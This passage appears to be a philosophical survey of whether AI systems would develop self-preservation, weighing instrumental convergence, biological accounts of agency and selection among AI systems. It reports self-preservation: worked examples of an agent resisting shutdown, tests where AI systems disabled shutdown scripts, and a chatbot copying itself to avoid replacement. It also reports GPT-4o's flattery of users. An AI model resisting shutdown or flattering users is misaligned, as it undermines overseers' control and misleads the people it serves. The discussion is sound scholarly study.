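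Finally, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of four others, there is only a one-in-five chance that today's is her favourite. Gallow gives an example in which this bias favours risking death, even though dying would end her choices. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for at most three rounds. She has four possible plans, to play zero, one, two or three times, and three of them begin with playing. If she can commit herself to a plan and is equally likely to choose any of them, there is a 75 per cent chance that she will risk her life in the first round.

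In this game, the safe option ends her choices. In most real situations death ends them, and Gallow accepts that choosing to have more options may then coincide with choosing to survive. His result is still a good reason to reject the claim that survival is useful to nearly any agent in nearly any situation. But he cannot say which decisions a real agent would usually face. If most resemble Turner's shutdown example more than Russian roulette, agents with random desires would often protect themselves.

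The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but reply that we can assume more about its environment. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for self-preservation is more likely to lead to disaster. In the worked example, raising the chance that the operator stops the agent from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the gain from resisting from 0.4 to 0.72. But even in a hostile environment, the agent gains nothing from resisting if each replacement pursues the same goal equally well.

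### Power, and having more than one goal

Tarsney's conclusion falls between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of outcomes, and he also draws the agent's goals at random. He studies power, which he thinks covers most of the means on Bostrom's list. Survival counts because a living agent has at least some power to pursue its goals and would lose all of it by dying.

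He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not help us much to predict behaviour. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, one option might let it choose between two outcomes with no risk of failure, while another adds a third outcome but carries some risk. Whether the extra outcome is worth the risk depends on how strongly the agent prefers it. The prediction becomes more reliable as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well by its own standards as in any other position, whatever it wanted. A chess robot that can do little except move pieces is far from having absolute power.

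An agent with several goals may also refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often show only that power would make an agent more likely to achieve a goal. They would also have to show that the agent would pursue power despite its other goals, even if, in the worst case, this meant completely disempowering humanity. People often refuse to pursue one goal at the expense of others. For example, a woman who wants to live may still refuse to take a child's place in a lifeboat.

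In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only compared with some particular alternative. Promoting a goal seems to mean making it more likely, which requires something to compare the action with. Doing nothing can't always be that comparison, because then doing nothing could never promote a goal, and a job applicant who will get the post unless he pesters the department does promote his goal by doing nothing.

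Sharadin argues that whether almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources depends on the alternative. For most goals, an agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than none, but that reason is dangerous only when those are the agent's only two options. A reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On that view, a millionaire who gets another dollar is no closer to having his gum.

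Some goals, such as calculating more digits of pi, can never be completed, so an agent pursuing them could always use more resources. Sharadin replies that pursuing moderate resources may still be better, because trying to get extreme amounts is harder and can fail in worse ways. This reply depends on the agent's abilities, so it is weaker for very capable agents.

Although Sharadin writes about resources, the same question applies to shutdown. In the worked example, resisting raises the agent's chance of success by 0.4 compared with doing nothing. But the agent might instead be able to explain to the operator why the task needs another hour. If this reduced the chance of a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent's chance of success would be 0.82, and forcible resistance would add only 0.08. Even a slight reluctance to defy the operator could outweigh that gain. An agent whose only goal was the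 task would still resist if resisting had no drawbacks.

### Whether an agent must protect its goals

Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals even more fundamental than surviving, at least for software that can easily copy itself or move to another machine. Such an agent cares mainly that something continues to pursue its goals. A system that wants to keep its goals might resist being stopped, because engineers may want to stop it in order to retrain it. Omohundro says that the chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its final goals, for example by adopting the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

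Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from choosing ends for good reasons, and instrumental convergence concerns only means. They say that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a means required for any goal it has.

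Suppose a robot wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and on Monday it presses a button that will make it want to make stamps instead from Tuesday onwards. On Tuesday it makes stamps, and it still does what it can to achieve its goal, because it no longer wants paperclips. But on Monday it still judges its options by how many paperclips they will lead to, as in Häggström's argument, so pressing the button seems as foolish as breaking its paperclip machine. Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, likewise judges a change of desires by the desires she has before it.

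Southan and his colleagues have a better case if the robot's goal is to make paperclips only for as long as it wants to. Pressing the button would then not frustrate that goal. Whether an agent has a reason to protect its goal therefore depends on whether the goal covers times when the agent no longer holds it.

### Goals that last only while someone wants them

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that instrumental convergence projects a feature of evolved creatures onto machines. Natural selection built animals whose goals persist from one situation to the next, and they must stay alive to achieve nearly all of them. People are so used to such creatures that they assume anything with a goal will hold on to it in the same way. But a chess program's goal covers only one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists when someone switches it off just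 before checkmate.

Boudry thinks designers should always make an AI system's goals conditional and limited in time, so that the system does a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. They could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero. He accepts that blind selection among machines could produce a robust drive for self-preservation, but denies that greater intelligence or more complex, long-term objectives would do so.

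He is right that having a goal does not imply having a persistent one. But evolved creatures have conditional goals too. A waiter bringing soup to a customer will stop if she cancels the order, and does not try to prevent her from cancelling. Engineers could also build a machine with a persistent goal, deliberately or by mistake. The kind of goal a system has is what matters, and its origin is only indirect evidence of that.

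Conditional goals are also harder to specify than Boudry's rule suggests. Suppose the agent in the worked example scores 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. If a cancelled task also scores 0, the agent expects 0.9 if it carries on and 0 if the operator cancels, so it has a reason to prevent the cancellation. If a cancelled task scores 1, it has a reason to provoke one. It would be indifferent only if a cancelled task scored exactly 0.9, and that figure would change whenever its chance of success did. A penalty for resisting works only if the agent expects to receive it, which it might not if it could resist unnoticed. The waiter avoids these difficulties because he doesn't try to influence what customers order. Designers would have to give a system the same lack of interest in influencing its future instructions.

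A more practical reply is that developers now train AI systems to work on long, open-ended tasks with little supervision. Tarsney explains that they have an incentive to do this because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. Such training rewards persistence. A system that writes software for hours has to recover from crashes, missing files and failed tests, and it may learn a general tendency to get round whatever stops it from finishing, including a person trying to switch it off, even if nobody intended that.

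A system can pursue a goal through a long task and still give it up when the instruction is withdrawn, just as a builder who has worked on a house for a year may stop the day the client cancels the contract. Developers can interrupt a system during training and reward it for stopping, so long tasks make self-preservation more likely but not inevitable. We would have to test the systems to find out what they have learned.

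### When survival stops serving the goal

Self-preservation as a means to another goal can look exactly like selfishness. Omohundro said in his talk that the chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and it might harm anyone who came near the plug. But the robot has no concern for its own good. It protects itself for the same reason it would protect its chessboard, which is that it needs both to play chess.

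Valuing survival as a means differs from valuing it for its own sake when survival no longer helps achieve the goal. Once the coffee robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself unless it expects another order or wants to make sure that nobody spills the cup. A person who fears death still fears it after she finishes her work. If an operator offers to replace the chess robot with a machine that will win more games, the robot should accept if it believes him, whereas a selfish agent would want something for itself in return.

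This difference may rarely show in behavior if the goal can never be completed. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible always has another game to play, and if it trusts no successor to play as well as it does, it will protect itself for as long as it can. We would have to change its circumstances to tell its motive from a fear of death, for example by offering it a successor it had good reason to trust.

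## Self-maintenance as a condition of being alive or being an agent

The chess robot protects itself only to win games. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that striving to continue needs no further goal. In his *Ethics*, published in 1677, he claimed that each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being, and that this striving (*conatus* in Latin) is the thing's essence. This included stones. If he was right, self-preservation doesn't depend on evolution, and a mind of any origin would have it.

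Spinoza argued that nothing in a thing's own nature can destroy it, so whatever destroys it must come from outside. He concluded that people who kill themselves have been overcome by external causes. This account is hard to apply to the male antechinus, whose own stress hormones help to kill him after mating. Spinoza also concluded that everything strives to preserve itself, which goes further than his premise. A stone contains nothing that would destroy it, but it does nothing to protect itself from a hammer. Later writers made a similar claim about living things only, and gave a different reason for it.

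### Metabolism and need

A stone can last a million years without doing anything, but a mouse that stops breathing dies within minutes. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this difference explains why living things have purposes. An organism constantly replaces the matter in its body and survives only while this exchange continues, so it needs things from its surroundings. In a 1968 essay quoted at length in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), Jonas wrote of metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". He added that a clock is a single thing only because people treat its parts as one, while an organism makes itself a single thing through its own activity.

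In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this idea more precise. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep the network going and form its boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the molecules close enough together to keep reacting. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat vaporises the wax it burns, but it doesn't form a boundary.

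*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* adds that flames appear spontaneously, whereas every organism descends from an earlier one. If such ancestry were essential, a cell that chemists assembled from scratch would not count as an organism, even if it matched a bacterium molecule for molecule. But it would starve without food like the bacterium, so its ancestry seems irrelevant to what it needs.

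Autopoiesis alone does not explain striving. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that a system either keeps its organisation or loses it, with nothing better or worse in between. Suppose a cell dies when its store of fuel falls below 20 units. It is as much alive with 21 units as with 80, and Maturana and Varela's definition does not imply that it will act on the difference. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that its state is moving towards such a limit and to reverse the trend in time. The cell is adaptive if it swims towards sugar when its store has fallen to 50, rather than drifting until it starves.

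Maturana and Varela originally described living things as machines without purposes, and thought that observers read purposes into them. Varela later changed his mind, partly under Jonas's influence. An adaptive cell behaves the same way on both views, but continuing to exist is good for the cell only on the later one.

### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built a definition of agency on this work. They began with the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. This gave them three conditions:

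1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. Gas in a jar fails this condition, because the jar holds it together.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. A kitten that its mother warms fails, because the mother does the warming.
3. **Normativity.** The system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease fails, because it serves no goal of the person who has it.

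It is tempting to explain the second condition by saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it, and a woman who dives off a cliff falls in nearly the same way as one who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, which we can write as

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. Agent and environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, at certain times. The diver does this when she pushes off, though gravity causes nearly all of her movement afterwards. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides which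 quantities count as p.

Their full definition is meant to explain how a system could meet all three conditions at once. It defines an agent as a network of processes, where each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down on its own. The network also regulates its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes, and its norms come from what it needs to keep going. On this definition, any agent preserves itself to some extent.

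Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent may preserve something other than a body, such as a pattern of nerve activity, a habit or a social practice. Smoking is a simple example, since each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next. The habit maintains itself while it damages the smoker's lungs. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a series of such forms of autonomy from the first self-maintaining cells to human beings.

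Self-sacrifice is hard to reconcile with the definition. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, he is surely acting, but his action will end every process in his body. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that he maintains his character or his way of life. But he maintains it for only a few seconds, and he might have kept it for decades if he had run away and regretted doing so. It seems more natural to say that he acted for his friends' sake, and that some actions do nothing to maintain the agent.

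### A bacterium, a robot vacuum and a language model

The table applies the three conditions to a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a robot vacuum that returns to its charger when its battery is low, and a language model answering a user.

| Condition | Bacterium | Robot vacuum | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Met. It builds its own membrane and replaces its parts | Mostly not met. A factory made its parts, and they last whether or not it runs | Not met. Its activity produces neither its stored numbers nor the computers that use them |
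| Interactional asymmetry | Met. It changes how its tail-like flagella rotate as the sugar level changes | Met in a simple way. It steers, and goes to the charger without help | Partly met. It usually waits for a request, but what it writes affects what it does next |
| Normativity | Met. It starves if it fails to find food | Barely met. It stops if the battery runs out, but designers chose its other goals | Not met in ordinary use. A bad answer neither harms it nor changes it |

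The robot vacuum is the hardest to classify. Its charge lets it drive to the charger, which restores the charge, and either process would soon stop without the other. Taken literally, the definition might count the vacuum as a very simple agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that a system is not a model of agency if it follows only norms imposed from outside. Designers did set the level at which the vacuum recharges, say 15 per cent, but it would stop working without electricity whatever they decided. A better reason to exclude the vacuum is that it maintains so little of itself. A worn brush stays worn until someone replaces it, whereas a bacterium rebuilds the parts it swims with. This is a difference of degree, and engineers could reduce it by building machines that repair themselves.

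The language model can do far more than the vacuum, but it is less like the bacterium. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) explains how GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, works. The program turns a text into numbers, passes them through 96 processing blocks and calculates a probability for each of 50,257 possible next words or parts of words. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers it learned in training stay the same throughout, and the growing text is its only memory from one step to the next.

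Many newer systems can also save notes, run programs and work for hours on one request, so they come closer to meeting the second condition. But the company that runs them still supplies the electricity, repairs the computers and keeps the files. Training does not seem to meet the third condition. Bad answers during training lead to changes in the model, but those changes follow a standard that engineers chose, and a model that scores badly does not run down as a starving cell does.

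### The free-energy principle

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to describe self-maintenance with mathematics that could apply to any cell or brain. His free-energy principle starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a narrow range of states. A healthy person's temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees, and a fish is nearly always in water. In a probability model of a creature's usual states, the states that would kill it have a low probability. Friston calls the improbability of a sensory input its surprise, which he measures as −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of input s under the model. Roughly speaking, a creature stays alive by keeping its average surprise low.

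To calculate surprise exactly, a creature would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston suggests that it reduces another quantity instead, called free energy, or F, which is never smaller than surprise:

F ≥ −ln p(s)

Free energy is surprise plus a penalty for a wrong estimate of what caused a creature's sensory input. The creature can reduce it by correcting the estimate or by acting to change the input.

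Suppose a fish's gills are dry. Under the model, this has a probability of 0.02, so surprise is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. The model also implies that a fish with dry gills has a 50% chance of being out of the water. If the fish estimates this chance at only 10%, the penalty is about 0.37, and F is about 4.28. Correcting the estimate lowers F to 3.91. If the fish then flops back into the water and its gills are wet, which has a probability of 0.98, surprise falls to about 0.02.

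These equations do not show that the fish wants to live. A marble in a bowl spends most of its time at the bottom, so we could model its other positions as surprising and say that the marble reduces its surprise by rolling back down. Friston's mathematics describes how a system that persists will appear to behave, which doesn't imply that the system is trying to persist. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a related criticism in 2022, arguing that researchers often confuse a boundary in a statistical model with a physical boundary that an organism maintains.

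Engineers first train a language model to reduce −ln p for the next word in a text, which is surprise in exactly Friston's sense. The model gets better at predicting text, but its predictions have nothing to do with whether it continues to exist.

Critics have also asked why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that animals like us do not expect to sit hungry in the dark, so doing that would be very surprising under our model. This is a good answer, but it means that the model's probabilities serve as preferences. Low surprise therefore leads to self-preservation only for creatures whose usual states include staying alive. A model of a salmon's whole life, for example, would give a high probability to swimming upstream and dying.

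### Acting as one agent

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from decisions instead of metabolism. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she asks what makes a movement someone's action and not just something that happens in her. If a craving drives a man's hand to a bottle, he has not acted, because he has not decided, as a whole person, whether the craving is a reason to drink. Korsgaard concludes that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles, and that they act badly when they fail to unify themselves. She compares a bad action to a house that lets in the rain, which is a bad house because houses are for shelter. In her view nobody can opt out of these standards, because someone who ignored them entirely would not be acting.

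David Enoch replied to Korsgaard in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't aim to unify itself. If we tell it that it isn't really acting, it can answer that it is content with something very similar to action. Korsgaard's defenders object that anyone who asks why she should be an agent is already looking for a reason, which only agents do. Enoch responds that even if we can't stop playing a game, we may have no reason to try to win it.

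Humans may be unable to become shmagents, but engineers might build a system that makes and carries out plans just as effectively without anything like Korsgaard's unity. Her argument would then imply that the system was not an agent in her sense, but it would not help us predict what the system would do.

Even if Korsgaard is right, keeping one's agency unified does not imply wanting to survive. An agent has to stay unified while it decides and acts, but it need not exist afterwards. Socrates refused to escape from prison and drank hemlock because he thought escaping would be unjust. Escaping would have prolonged his life, but on Korsgaard's account he would have betrayed the principles that made him who he was. She wrote in 1996 that violating one's deepest commitments can be as bad as death or worse. An artificial mind with this kind of unity might resist engineers who tried to give it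 conflicting values, but still accept being switched off when its work was done.

### Whether current AI systems have anything at stake

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called survival the most basic goal of any agent. He told *The Economist* that practically every entity learns to survive before it learns anything else. Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, replied in *The Conversation* in 2026, and the Romanian news site Digi24 describes his argument in detail.

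Marshall points out that natural selection did not give any rabbit an instruction to stay alive. He also distinguishes staying alive from staying switched on. Even when nothing is chasing it, a rabbit digests food, fights infection and repairs its tissues. The lining of its gut absorbs food, and its body uses that food to rebuild the lining every few days. A rabbit's life consists of this activity, and when it stops for good, the rabbit is dead. An AI system that disables a shutdown script, as some have done in safety tests, can continue its task, but it does not produce or repair what keeps it running. People can also switch it back on after a shutdown. Harari accepts that it is unclear what death would mean for an AI.

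The word "agent" has more than one meaning in this dispute. Barandiaran and colleagues quote a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A language model that operates a computer fits this definition, but the definition does not imply that the model aims to survive. By Barandiaran and colleagues' own definition, agents maintain themselves, but present language models are not agents. Harari needs one meaning that makes his claim true of both organisms and AI systems. Instrumental convergence might connect the two meanings, but only for systems with suitable goals in suitable circumstances.

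At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Harari went further and said that recent experience had shown that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. The science writer Amanda Gefter disputes such claims in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). One of her examples is a chatbot that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped to develop the methods behind modern AI, described in a lecture. The chatbot learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, which Hinton took as evidence that it did not want to be shut down. Gefter found from the transcripts that researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They had also given it a company email explaining that the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also made clear how the chatbot could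 copy itself.

Gefter concludes that the chatbot did not care about being shut down until a human told it to care. The researchers actually told it to care about renewable energy, and copying itself was a way to keep promoting it. This fits Hinton's answer to her question, which was a version of the argument for instrumental convergence. But it does not support his remark that such systems want to survive "like we do", since people usually want to go on living even when they have no task to finish.

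The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Gefter that people imagine a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. Nobody worries that Sora, a video-generating program, will try to stop people from switching it off before it finishes a video. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a desire from fluent talk about desires. It is less reassuring about systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, because Sora has no way to interfere with its own shutdown.

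Marshall leaves open whether AI could ever maintain itself in something like the way living things do. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. Either way, it would take a further argument to show that a system that doesn't maintain itself has nothing at stake. Suppose engineers copied every detail of a novelist's brain into a computer program, and the program went on trying to finish her novel. It would depend on technicians for electricity and would not repair itself. But if it really wanted to finish the book, it would have the kind of desire that Bernard Williams thought makes death bad for people.

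A defender of the biological view could deny that the program really wanted anything, but this would assume that only self-maintaining systems have desires, which the example calls into question. Barandiaran and colleagues' view is more flexible. They allow patterns of brain activity to count as self-maintaining, so the program might be an agent if it reproduced those patterns in the right way. Their definition therefore gives us a reason to doubt that today's language models have concerns of their own, but it allows that some machines could have them even if they depend on people for power and repairs.

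### Machines with vulnerable bodies

Most robots have hard bodies and do not regulate their own internal condition. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots from soft materials full of sensors that detect damage, and having them keep their internal states within the limits they need to go on working. They thought that such a robot might develop something equivalent to feelings, which would give it a reason to prefer some outcomes to others and help it act sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

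Damage sensors alone would not give a robot its own reason to maintain itself. If a programmer subtracts ten points from the robot's score whenever something punctures its skin, the robot has one more externally imposed goal. It would be more like an organism if the puncture drained a fluid that powered its controller, because damage would then weaken the processes that guide its behaviour. It would be closer still if it could also rebuild its skin. Such a robot might or might not feel anything, but it would maintain itself for a reason other than completing a task. It could therefore have reason to refuse if an operator offered to replace it with a successor that would do its job better.

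Man and Damasio hoped that a robot with feelings would behave well if designers also linked its feelings to those of others. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, sees a danger in the same direction of research. He argues that the more plausible threat from AI is that digital systems will develop agency like that of living things. He says current systems pursue only goals that people assign to them, but a system that gathered energy to maintain and reproduce itself could come into conflict with people over resources, even if it was no more intelligent than a bacterium.

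## Natural selection acting on machines

A machine that gathered energy and built copies of itself would evolve, whatever its designers intended. Present AI systems do not live like that, and some scientists find this reassuring. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve one. Their argument has four steps:

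1. Animals try to survive, and some try to dominate others, because natural selection built these drives into their nervous systems.
2. Intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal, and does not supply the goal.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
4. AI systems therefore have no drive to survive or dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

Zador and LeCun distinguish intelligence from dominance by pointing out that female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the equally intelligent males fight each other for mates. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that humans combine intelligence with a desire for power only because they evolved by competing.

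The conclusion follows only if natural selection is the sole possible source of these drives. If instrumental convergence is right, an agent could also protect itself as a means to some other goal. A separate objection to the third step is that selection may already be acting on AI systems.

### Selection among competing systems

The American AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made this objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs only variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, and he argues that competition between companies and between states will supply all three. Customers want systems for different jobs, so developers will build many kinds. New systems resemble old ones because engineers modify an existing system or reuse the data and methods that produced it. The best-performing systems will attract more users and imitators. Hendrycks notes that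 the Price equation, from which Hamilton's rule follows, requires only that later individuals resemble earlier ones, so AI systems need not reproduce as animals do.

He also argues that selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs never to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser instruction have more options, so their owners will tend to take business from the others.

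Hendrycks also compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. Suppose there are 1,000 of each. Every year companies retire 20 per cent of the easy ones but only 10 per cent of the entangled ones, and they copy the survivors of both kinds at the same rate. Even if none of the systems has any desire to stay on, the ratio of entangled systems to easy ones grows by an eighth each year (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125), so after six years there are about twice as many entangled systems as easy ones.

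Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's information, often at others' expense. A program that takes over a clerk's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. He accepts that a worker bee's fatal sting is also selfish in this sense, and that a selfish system might sacrifice itself for similar systems. His usage is therefore close to Dawkins's metaphor of the selfish gene. Even if he is right about which systems will spread, we can't infer that they will care about their own good.

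Selection also made humans cooperative, but Hendrycks doubts that the same processes would protect people from AI. Reciprocity would work only while people had something to offer in return. Kin selection could lead AI systems to favour each other over people, because they resemble each other much more than they resemble humans. He also expects AI to evolve quickly. A gene variant with a 5 per cent advantage needed 140 generations to become common, which would take less than five months at one generation a day.

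### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet the three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how accurately individuals copy their features and how much success depends on those features rather than on luck. He treated these respects as dimensions of a space, with paradigmatic cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but have no source of new variants.

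The table applies some of the differences that Boudry and Friederich discuss to three examples.

| | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Dogs under a breeder's control | Commercial AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers, some of them very large |
| Where an individual's features come from | Mostly one parent, though bacteria also exchange genes | Two parents | Earlier versions, competitors' products and published research |
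| What decides which variants multiply | Whether they survive the drug | The breeder's wishes | The choices of developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. When a breeder controls reproduction, animals with the traits the breeder wants multiply. People have often wanted meek and obedient dogs, so a dog that bites its owner may leave no puppies. This process meets all three conditions for natural selection, yet it favours the opposite of selfishness.

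They therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two senses of selection. To show that selection acts on AI, he uses a broad sense that includes a farmer choosing which cows to breed. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks. These animals are products of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces, so they are poor evidence about what developers will produce.

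Hendrycks had anticipated this point in an appendix, where he argued that developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference whether we call the process artificial or natural. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records and regulators set standards. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than aircraft do and that engineers understand it less well.

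The dispute depends partly on what the people choosing can observe. If buyers could recognise the entangled systems in the worked example and bought 12 per cent fewer copies of them, the easy ones would spread instead (0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792, just under 0.8). If buyers couldn't tell the difference, the entangled ones would spread even though a person had approved every purchase. Farmers who choose to spray insecticide can likewise breed resistant insects without intending to. In the same way, people can carefully select AI systems for one trait while unintentionally selecting for another. Hendrycks needs only this possibility, so accusing him of shifting between two senses doesn't fully answer him. He would still have to show that the traits people overlook are mostly selfish ones.

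### Foxes and fighting dogs

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment to test how far selective breeding can change an animal's character. He and Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes for tameness alone. They observed how each young fox reacted when a person approached and tried to touch it, and let only about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breed. Some pups in the sixth generation whined for attention and licked the experimenters. Trut reported in 1999 that such foxes made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, whose foxes attacked people who came near the cage.

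Some tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or spotted coats, and Belyaev thought selection for tameness had produced these traits too. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this, though they did not deny that selection had made the foxes tamer. The foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding foxes for decades and some already had spotted coats. This criticism makes the foxes weaker evidence that selecting for one trait brings a predictable set of others, an effect we might otherwise have feared or hoped for in AI.

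Animals bred to be friendly still protect themselves. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry observes that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle when people try to slaughter them, after thousands of years of domestication. Farmers had reasons to breed calmer cattle, but a cow that no longer avoided injury would have been less useful to them. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so developers may have fewer self-protective instincts to remove. Livestock inherited their instinct for self-preservation from wild ancestors, so they can't show whether selection by people would create one where none existed.

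Boudry and Friederich cite fighting dogs as proof that domestication does not guarantee safety, since a breeder may want aggression. An army could similarly select AI systems for their ability to kill. Fighting dogs also show that aggression need not come with self-preservation. Dogfighters valued "gameness", a dog's willingness to keep fighting when exhausted or badly hurt. Breeding for gameness, if it succeeded, would have made a dog more dangerous to its opponent and less careful of its own life.

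Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and reported in 2022 that breed accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour between individuals. We should not assume, then, that a breed's history determines how each dog behaves. But most modern breeders have selected mainly for appearance, so we learn less from this about selection for behaviour than we do from the foxes.

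Biologists also disagree about how to define domestication. Boudry and Friederich define it by human control of reproduction. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) defend a definition that, by their own account, largely removes the distinction between domesticated species and species that live alongside people, such as rats and pigeons, which choose their own mates. If AI systems came to resemble rats and pigeons, calling the systems domesticated would give us no reason to expect them to obey.

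### What developers and customers reward

Boudry thinks companies, customers and regulators mostly reward AI systems for being obedient and helpful. In the Human Progress essay he notes that companies rush to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges someone to leave a spouse, and that some chatbots have become so cautious that customers find them boring. On this account, users would soon abandon a system that resisted them.

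Customers also reward systems that please them but may not be good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given more weight to users' ratings of answers, and users can prefer flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, many users protested because they were attached to it. The company quickly restored it for paying customers, and also made the replacement friendlier. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

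This is a small example of what Hendrycks described. A trait that made users fond of GPT-4o kept it in service longer, and engineers then copied the trait into its successor. We can explain this without supposing that GPT-4o wanted to survive. OpenAI was still able to retire the model, so the case also supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers remain in control.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises outside human control. They think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports their objection that people have bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect whether a farmer can control them,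 whereas developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability. This may reduce the cognitive advantage that lets people control them.

Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the best now easily beat every human player but are no harder to control. This shows that skill at one narrow task does not bring a desire for power. The example is weaker evidence about systems that can use a computer, write programs and understand how people supervise them, because a chess program could not escape control even if it had a reason to.

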